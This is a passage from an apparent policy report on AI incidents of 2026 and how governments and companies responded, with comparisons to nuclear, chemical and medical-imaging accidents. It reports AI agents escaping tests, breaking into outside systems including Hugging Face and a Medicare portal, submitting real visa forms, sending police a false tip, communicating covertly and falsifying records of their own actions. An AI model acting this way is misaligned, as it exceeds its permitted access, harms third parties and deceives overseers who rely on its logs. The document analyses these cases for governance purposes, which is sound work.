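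Staff can push a company towards caution too. By August several senior people in safety and ethics had left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. Skilled researchers are scarce and competitors would hire them, so losing them can set a company back more than a two-week delay. Freedman also expected market pressure to partly determine how long OpenAI's caution would last.

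Some observers doubted that OpenAI was being cautious or contrite. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called its first announcement a publicity exercise that happened to admit fault, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. OpenAI did use the announcement to describe how capable its models were and to invite security teams to apply for access. But publicity alone doesn't explain why the company later shelved a model and published embarrassing details about warnings it had missed.

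### What outsiders could investigate

Executives of other AI companies were pressing OpenAI for details within days of the disclosure, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. The investigators spent six days at its offices, received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and could question staff. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. Wijk and colleagues call this an excellent precedent.

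OpenAI also restricted the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the investigators looked almost entirely at the last week. The scope excluded the first messages between agents in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they considered how their wording might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

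Because of these limits, outsiders studied the models closely but hardly examined the company. The warnings in May and the decision to resume testing in July matter for judging whether OpenAI was careless, and the public knows about them only from OpenAI. According to Forlini, the company also never published the instructions it had given the agents. An aviation accident investigator would normally want to know what the airline's managers had been told and what they did about it, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to investigate OpenAI's managers in this way.

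On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

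Outsiders can't settle which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company needs to protect secrets, especially about models that can hack, but a researcher can have good reasons for breaking a rule that protects them. Whichever account is right, the dismissals may make other employees less willing to speak up. The three wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If employees become more hesitant to talk to outside evaluators, OpenAI will get fewer early warnings like those it failed to act on in May, and evaluators will depend even more on what the company chooses to show them.

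### Calls to slow down together

In the weeks after the breach, AI researchers and executives signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter calling for coordination on the speed of AI development, including between countries. Axios describes it as a joint effort by all the frontier companies. Anthropic says more precisely that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed. The word "pacing" is vague enough to suit people who want different things. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explained it as companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length of delay.

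Some executives went further than their companies' plans. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace "across labs and across countries". Anthropic wrote on 31 August that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for such coordination as soon as possible. The race models suggest that a company can sincerely want such a rule and still keep training until one exists.

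Anthropic had good reason to include the word "lawful", because American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. An agreement to delay new models could count as such a restriction even if its purpose is safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

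On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The case will be difficult for the subscribers because American courts generally want evidence of an actual agreement, and companies don't break the law merely by holding similar opinions or acting alike. OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed openly in August about whether a pause was necessary, which is evidence against a secret deal.

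The suit could discourage cooperation even before a court rules. Lawyers may tell executives to stop discussing release dates with rivals, or even to stop praising a slowdown in public. Pausing alone is legally safer than coordinating a pause with rivals, but a company that does so loses ground to them. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Regulators could at least tell companies that they may share information about breaches and test methods, which would have helped in July, when several companies were using the same faulty test environment. An agreement on how fast to develop AI would be much harder to defend unless a government required it.

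## What governments did after the 2026 breaches

No government made AI companies slow down after the breaches. The White House got six companies to sign a voluntary accord in September 2026, told developers in October to report incidents or face consequences, and in November advised federal agencies to be more lenient with companies that report. The European Union questioned two developers under an existing law, shortly after postponing other parts of that law.

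### From July to December

Several incidents that came to light in the autumn involved governments' own systems. An OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to an email inbox for the general public. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared early findings instead of finishing its investigation first.

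In the United States, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. In another test, a model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide.

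| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | An Anthropic model sends the false tip to Philadelphia's police; Anthropic notices in late September |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its agents hacked Hugging Face |
| 27 July | The EU's delay of its high-risk AI rules comes into force |
| 30 July to 18 September | Anthropic, Meta and Google disclose or confirm that their models broke into other organisations |
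| By 23 September | The public learns of the Medicare breach |
| 29 September | President Donald Trump signs the accord with six companies, and an order renaming AI |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, a task force |
| Early October | Anthropic discloses the visa applications |
| 9 October | The task force tells companies to disclose incidents immediately |
| By mid-October | The EU's AI Office sends its first enforcement requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
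| 16 October | Three US agencies publish guidance on incidents |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| Mid-November | The task force advises agencies to limit liability for companies that report |
| November | Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discuss AI in Shenzhen |

### Six steps in Washington

| Step | Legal force and penalty | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Order renaming AI | Binds federal agencies; no penalty for companies | Any safety measure |
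| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary; no penalty | The speed of development, any duty to tell the government or the public about incidents, and companies that didn't sign |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates agencies and advises; creates no rules or penalties | Any role for Congress or the states |
| Disclosure directive | A public statement that threatens unspecified consequences | A definition of an incident, and when the time for reporting starts |
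| Guidance on incidents | Voluntary; no penalty | A severity scale, and cases in which an attacker directed the agent |
| Liability advice | Advice to agencies for 12 months; nothing binding | Private lawsuits and suits by states |

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the accord, while Microsoft and Amazon did not. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.

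Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In Gan's model of the race, such an accord makes AI development somewhat safer but no slower.

The promise could still have some legal force. If a signatory advertised outside audits that never took place, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general could sue it for deceiving customers. But the commitments are so general that a company could probably meet them with a superficial audit. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The president's signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law, and only eleven days earlier, subscribers had sued four AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down.

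The executive order issued the same day required agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term keeps the old legal definition for now, but Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. A new definition could matter more than the new name because it could change which systems AI laws cover.

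On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders include the head of the FTC. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that at its first meeting the task force commissioned a study of AI's risks and did not discuss new laws or rules.

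By then the task force had already issued its directive. The visa applications prompted it, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). "Companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", the task force wrote, and it warned that it would not tolerate delay. Officials probably could not have punished anyone for ignoring the directive. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) cites legal experts who think existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak to punish companies that did. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without authorisation. A company whose agent escaped from a test can argue that nobody there intended the break-in.

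A week later, NIST, NSA and CISA supplied the definitions that the directive lacked. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Under these definitions, the OpenAI agent that reached the internet without permission in late May would have counted as at least a near miss, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Google would also have had trouble leaving out Gemini's break-ins on the grounds that they weren't "misalignment".

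Much of the guidance addresses the mistakes made that summer. Under the guidance, developers should limit communication between agents to intended channels, build ways to shut agents down quickly, and verify that agents are contained before work resumes after an incident. In July, OpenAI had restarted its tests without understanding the message board it had just wiped. Companies face no penalty for ignoring any of the ten recommended practices, though a court might one day use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

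In mid-November the task force changed its approach and advised agencies to set explicit limits on regulatory liability for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, because the old standards for taking action could discourage companies from sharing information. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent, attributes this account to an unnamed official. A developer would want to see the limits in an agency's own rules before relying on them.

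### Why the White House acted in late September

The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's admission and five weeks before the midterm elections. Officials were already thinking about AI risks in May, when they were considering rules on the release of new models, so ignorance doesn't explain the ten-week gap.

The government may have reacted once agents had touched its own systems. That would explain the October directive, which the visa applications prompted, but it fits the accord poorly, because Anthropic didn't disclose the applications publicly until October and the Medicare portal belonged to a foreign government. Anthropic also reported the applications to the US government, so the White House may have known about them before the public did. Without the date of that report, outsiders can't tell whether it influenced the accord.

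Polls showed public concern about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of respondents, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

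Such figures measure how worried people were, but not whether the breaches had made them more worried. Finding that out would require asking the same question before July and again afterwards. Americans were wary of AI well before the breaches. The Pew Research Center found that 52% were more concerned than excited about it in 2023, and 50% in 2025. The breaches may have changed how much voters cared about AI rather than what they thought of it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes AI as a newly prominent issue in the campaign, but the concerns it reports from candidates of both parties (jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills) mostly had nothing to do with escaped agents.

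The approaching election explains the form of the response better than the other two factors do. A politician five weeks from an election needs something quick and visible, and Trump could sign an accord over lunch. He then took questions for about half an hour with the executives standing behind him. Data centres had become a problem for Republican candidates, and Trump also used the event to defend building more of them. He had reasons to avoid stricter measures, too. The Straits Times reports that people who run or invest in AI companies gave some of the biggest individual donations of 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million.

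If the election was the main reason, the administration should have become more lenient afterwards, and the liability advice did come within two weeks of the vote. But researchers had recommended something similar in September for nonpolitical reasons. The election also doesn't explain why the White House chose to focus on AI safety.

The run of disclosures most likely put AI incidents on the president's agenda, while the election set the date and favoured a ceremony over a rule. In July, officials could regard the Hugging Face breach as one company's mistake. In the eleven days before the accord, Google confirmed its own breaches, the public learned of the Medicare case, Axios reported tens of thousands of unpublicised episodes, and OpenAI shelved a model over its behaviour. This fits Kingdon's view that a single crisis is usually not enough to put a subject on the agenda. The evidence is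 circumstantial, since it rests on timing and on what the officials and companies stood to gain.

### What the reporting laws reward

No federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have escaped, and state laws only partly fill that gap. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. The shorter deadline will make little difference, because Fischer and Presta find that all three laws use essentially the same narrow definition of a reportable incident and that no known escape has clearly met it. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet it, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI.

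If companies must report only incidents that cause deaths or enormous damage, regulators learn only about the failures that ended badly. Yet the same failure can be harmless or disastrous depending on what the agent finds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one escape in 1,000 causes enough harm to be reported. The regulator then receives one report, after the harm, and doesn't hear about the other 999 escapes, which could have served as warnings. A high threshold also gives companies a reason to play down borderline cases, since they make the first assessment themselves.

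The EU's AI Act imposes a broader reporting duty, under which developers of the most powerful models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition covers deaths and injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents, but its guidance isn't binding.

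OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged its report insufficient. Fischer and Presta say that the office then opened an investigation in October. But an early December entry in the OECD's incident monitor describes the Commission as still preparing formal investigations, so the October step was probably a demand for information. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, two weeks after the agents' attack ended, which could limit any penalty over the breach itself. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

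GovAI criticises the EU's reporting rules for not requiring an independent outside investigation or making developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but the outside investigation into the Hugging Face breach took place only because OpenAI allowed it.

Reporting deadlines also depend on whether the clock starts at the event or at its detection. Anthropic's model sent its false tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. That was perhaps two weeks at most after Anthropic noticed, but more than two months after the model sent the tip, and the police complained about the delay. Starting the clock at detection lets a company with poor monitoring comply while reporting very late, but starting it at the event means a company can break the law without knowing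 that anything has happened. A law could avoid both problems by starting the clock at detection and separately requiring companies to review their records at fixed intervals.

### Punishing incidents or hearing about them

A government that wants safer AI has reason to punish companies for incidents, but it also needs those companies to report them. Companies decide whether to report much as they decided on the voluntary disclosures of the summer. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that reporting an incident would cost a company $30 million in fines and lawsuits. If the company doesn't report it, there is a 20% chance that the incident becomes public anyway and costs $100 million. The expected cost of staying silent is $20 million, which is less than the cost of reporting, so the company stays silent.

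A safe harbour is a promise to punish a company less, or not at all, for what it reports promptly. If this cuts the cost of reporting to $10 million, the company reports. The government could instead raise the chance of exposure to 40% through outside audits and logs that a company can't alter. Silence then costs $40 million on average, so the company reports in this case too.

The two policies affect safety differently, however. The safe harbour cuts the company's cost per incident from $20 million to $10 million, so it has less reason to prevent the next one. The higher chance of exposure raises that cost to $30 million, which gives the company more reason to prevent incidents. Better detection is therefore the stronger policy where a government can afford it, though a safe harbour is faster to set up. The November advice offered relief before the government had a reliable way to find incidents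 that companies hide.

The task force's public threat in October may also have discouraged companies from reporting incidents, because it came after Anthropic itself had reported the visa applications to the government. The officials had a reasonable complaint, since Anthropic had been slow to report some of its incidents. But a rival with a similar incident in its records could have concluded that it was safer to say nothing.

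GovAI proposed seven changes on 18 September, before any of the steps in Washington. Most of the proposed changes correspond to something that went wrong in 2026.

| GovAI's proposal | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | An OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet in May, and no outsider heard of it |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test |
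| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI set the limits of the outside inquiry into its agents |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face could say only that an unknown AI agent had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Some agents falsified records of their own actions |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Google spoke publicly only after a newspaper approached it |
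| Require plans to fix failures, and share the lessons | The same faulty test environment caused breaches at several developers |

The objections to these proposals are mostly practical. Hoefer points out that a useful report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove. Federal agencies can promise leniency on their own behalf, but they can't stop Philadelphia or a state attorney general from using the report in court. OpenAI already faces suits from eight states, so it has to consider how any admission would look to a jury.

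Reports of near misses could also overwhelm the officials who receive them. If companies reported 20,000 episodes and an official spent one hour on each, about eleven people would need a year just to read them. A large government could afford that, but only a few cases would get serious attention, so the severity scale that the federal agencies have left for later is important. Hackers would also want the reports that explain how agents escaped, so the government would have to protect those reports.

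Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Liability lets companies, which know their own systems, choose the cheapest precautions. But victims can sue only if they know they were harmed and who did it, and some of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed. A duty to report break-ins would therefore strengthen liability.

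The most serious objection to a safe harbour is that it could protect careless companies from the consequences. Under a narrower version, regulators could not use a prompt report as evidence against the company, but they could still penalise conduct they established from other evidence. A company that hid or repeated an incident would lose the protection. Companies would still face some risk, so they would probably report less than under full immunity, but more than under October's threat.

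### What stayed the same or loosened

The EU's amendments to the AI Act came into force six days after OpenAI's admission. They postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were postponed by a year to 2 August 2028. The proposal dated from 2025, so the delay was not a response to the breaches, which came too late to stop it. The delay mainly weakens protection against everyday harms, such as biased hiring systems. The postponed rules have little to do with agents escaping from tests, and the amendments left in place the duties for developers of powerful models, which the AI Office used in October.

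The US government's centre for testing AI models lost some of its independence from politics. Staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a Commerce Department body that helped write the October guidance, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Closer contact could help the White House react quickly when testers find something dangerous. But the White House has praised the companies' "self-policing" and might not welcome a finding that one of them had failed at it. Companies may also hesitate to send candid reports to people who could use them politically.

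Congress had passed no law in response to the breaches by early December. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that members were drafting bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the most far-reaching bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause development of advanced AI. By November, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

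The midterms made legislation more likely. Democrats won both houses by wide margins and take control in January 2027, before the task force's 120 days are over. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas, which could reveal what OpenAI's managers knew before July. A new law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so members of Congress may not lose votes by ignoring the subject. But the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups campaigning for AI safety did well, which could make some members less afraid to vote for strict rules.

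### The talks with China

An escaped agent could do more diplomatic damage in China than one did in Australia. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry during a test, Chinese officials would have little reason to assume it was an accident. They might retaliate before the company had finished its investigation. The two governments therefore have a reason to talk to each other about incidents, even if each wants to win the AI race.

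After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel is useful only if the government learns of an incident in time to use it, and the U.S. government still relies mostly on companies to report incidents voluntarily.

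Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Neither phrase commits anyone to a particular limit, and neither government has described a way to check what the other does.

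Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), did not find this in any written statement released after the talks. By contrast, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included that in their written accounts of the meeting.

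## Three Mile Island, Bhopal and the long-run record in other industries

Most of the AI cases are less than three years old, so nobody can say yet which reactions to them will last. Nuclear power, the chemical industry and medical imaging all had serious accidents between 1979 and 2009, and researchers have studied what companies did in the years that followed.

### Three Mile Island and the operators' own inspectors

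On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. An inquiry for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, concluded that the radiation had no measurable effect on people nearby. It blamed management more than equipment, and said the NRC itself was "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all".

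Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the heads of the companies that ran nuclear plants formed a joint committee, according to J. Samuel Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004). The committee created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which began work in January 1980 with an annual budget of $11 million from the operators. INPO sets standards, inspects plants and rates them. Its reports are confidential, so it relies on peer pressure among executives, which one scholar called "management by embarrassment".

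Each operator had a stake in the others' safety because a serious accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power for all of them. The operators also insured each other, because the Price-Anderson Act requires them all to contribute if an accident does more damage than the responsible company's insurance covers. Jack Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with the creation of INPO. But in 1979 the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor, far less than a plant cost to build, so the operators probably feared a political backlash more. Insurance became more important once INPO existed. Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. INPO's ratings also affect insurance costs, according to a presentation published by the Washington think tank CSIS, so a badly run plant costs its owner money even if it never has an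 accident.

The operators also hoped that policing themselves would keep the NRC from telling them how to manage their plants, but the NRC became stricter. It put full-time inspectors at every plant, made senior operators' licences harder to get, and from August 1980 refused new operating licences to plants without a satisfactory emergency plan. The NRC and INPO could also reinforce each other. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for two years because operators routinely slept on duty, and INPO pressed the owner's board into replacing the company's chief executive.

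According to Walker, American reactors produced power 50–60% of the time in the 1970s and 70% a decade later. After the mid-1980s, automatic emergency shutdowns and safety system failures became less frequent, and workers' radiation doses fell. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because there was no comparable group of plants outside it and the NRC's rules changed at the same time. Operators also had a commercial reason to improve, since a plant that breaks down less often sells more electricity.

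Critics thought the NRC had done too little. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) pointed to "high priority" safety issues that had remained open for nearly 20 years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how enforcement became stricter after the accident, then came under political attack from a Republican Congress in the 1990s. INPO still exists more than 45 years after the accident.

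The accident's effect on construction is easy to exaggerate, because reactor orders had already fallen sharply. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the accident. By early 1985 they had cancelled 28 plants, some of them nearly finished. Walker attributes the cancellations to weak demand for electricity, high interest rates, cost overruns, delays, protests and poor construction work. The NRC's new requirements raised costs further. As with Cruise, the accident made existing financial problems worse.

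### Chernobyl and a treaty in five months

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, governments adopted two treaties at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), one on early notification and one on emergency assistance. The notification treaty obliges a state to warn other countries about an accident whose radiation could cross the border and endanger them.

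The negotiators could build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had already issued in 1985. The notification treaty also required little of governments. They had to report accidents but not make reactors safer, and there was no binding treaty on reactor safety until 1994. Three Mile Island had led to no treaty, since its radiation didn't threaten other countries.

### Bhopal and a voluntary programme

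In December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all the association's members had to join. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such programmes, argues that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

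Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 recommended practices, but companies set their own targets. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association had not expelled any company for poor performance by the time King and Lenox evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

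King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants must report their emissions, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was about 0.045 standard deviations a year, measured among comparable plants. In a separate comparison of total emissions, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that joining gave companies some protection from outside pressure, and that the programme may have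 drawn more attention to those that stayed out.

The main objection is that companies chose whether to join. If companies that found it hard to cut pollution joined to get help, they would have improved slowly with or without the programme. When King and Lenox tried to allow for this by comparing each company with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant. In the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that too few companies joined or left during the period for this test to be precise. They also distrust the production figures, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the new level as 0.8, 8 or 80.

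Their own solution was to use reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Pressure from New Jersey officials on one of a company's plants, for example, may make the company more likely to join, but shouldn't directly affect pollution at its plant in Louisiana. In the published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The critique therefore weakened the case for King and Lenox's method but supported their conclusion.

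The programme seems to have done much better at preventing accidents than at reducing pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a figure of only 0.66. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates were reductions. One possible reason the programme did better on accidents is that an explosion costs the company a lot of money and makes the news, while slightly higher emissions do neither.

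In 2005 the association made outside certification mandatory. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later cited a government report in writing that his research with Lenox had helped the programme "achieve its promise". Later studies are less encouraging. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents, and *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* reports no discernible average effect on emissions. Accidents are rare, so the first study doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Still, an outside auditor may achieve little if a company loses nothing from a bad report.

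INPO could hurt a badly run plant more than the chemical association could hurt a polluter. It twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox also note that INPO had fewer members and that regulation limited competition between them. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that year, a co-chairman of the presidential commission suggested INPO as a model for oil companies but wanted any such body to supplement strong federal regulation. The White House accord has voluntary audits and no penalties, so it is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO.

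Bhopal also led Congress to create the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986. The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions then fell by almost half over the period King and Lenox studied. Nobody has shown that the inventory caused the decline, but without its records outsiders could not have discovered that Responsible Care's members were lagging behind nonmembers.

### Radiation overdoses and safer scanners

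In October 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned hospitals that a Los Angeles medical centre had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose in CT scans. The centre had set its scanner wrongly. The FDA eventually learned of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals. *The New York Times* published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over two years.

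*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examined whether the publicity changed what manufacturers invented. It compared patents from 2005 to 2015 in eight categories for reducing radiation risk with those in 132 other categories for the same kinds of machines. If scanner innovation had only been growing overall, patenting should have increased in both groups.

If the safety categories had followed the same trend as the other categories, each would have had about 1.63 patents per year. They each had 1.78 more, an increase of about 110%. This figure may be too high, because manufacturers could have moved engineers from other features to safety, which would have reduced the number of patents in the comparison group. When Galasso and Luo used other medical devices for comparison, the increase was 56–87%, or 36% in the strictest version.

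Some of the new safety features were simple, such as a warning when the dose was too high. Manufacturers also revived a method of building images that can cut the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known of it since the 1970s but had shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to compute a single image slice, while the usual method took 30 seconds. Even on modern computers it was slower at first, and radiologists had to get used to how the images looked.

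Customers seem to have driven the change. High-radiation scans of Medicare patients fell by about 20% compared with other scans and had not recovered by 2017, and hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners. A bill to require certification for operators of such machines had 134 co-sponsors in Congress but never passed. The journal version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2021) adds that large manufacturers introduced more new products in response than small ones did. An accident can therefore strengthen the companies that already lead a market.

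In Galasso and Luo's study of medical implants, patenting fell instead, because fear of lawsuits led suppliers to restrict sales of the materials that implant makers needed. Scanner makers kept their suppliers, already had a safer method and had customers willing to pay for it. Galasso and Luo's model suggests that fear of a product increases innovation when the product can be made much safer, and can reduce innovation when it can't.

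### When a crisis leads to an international agreement

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House, argue that binding global rules on AI may be possible only after a crisis. They studied the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. In their view, a crisis is most likely to produce lasting agreement if

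- it harms all the major powers about equally,
- suitable institutions already exist,
- the facts are clear, and
- someone has the authority to act quickly.

The financial crisis met all four conditions, and governments responded with the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution was responsible. During the pandemic, governments disputed the facts and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization had no power to enforce a common response.

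The table applies the four conditions to the older accidents as well.

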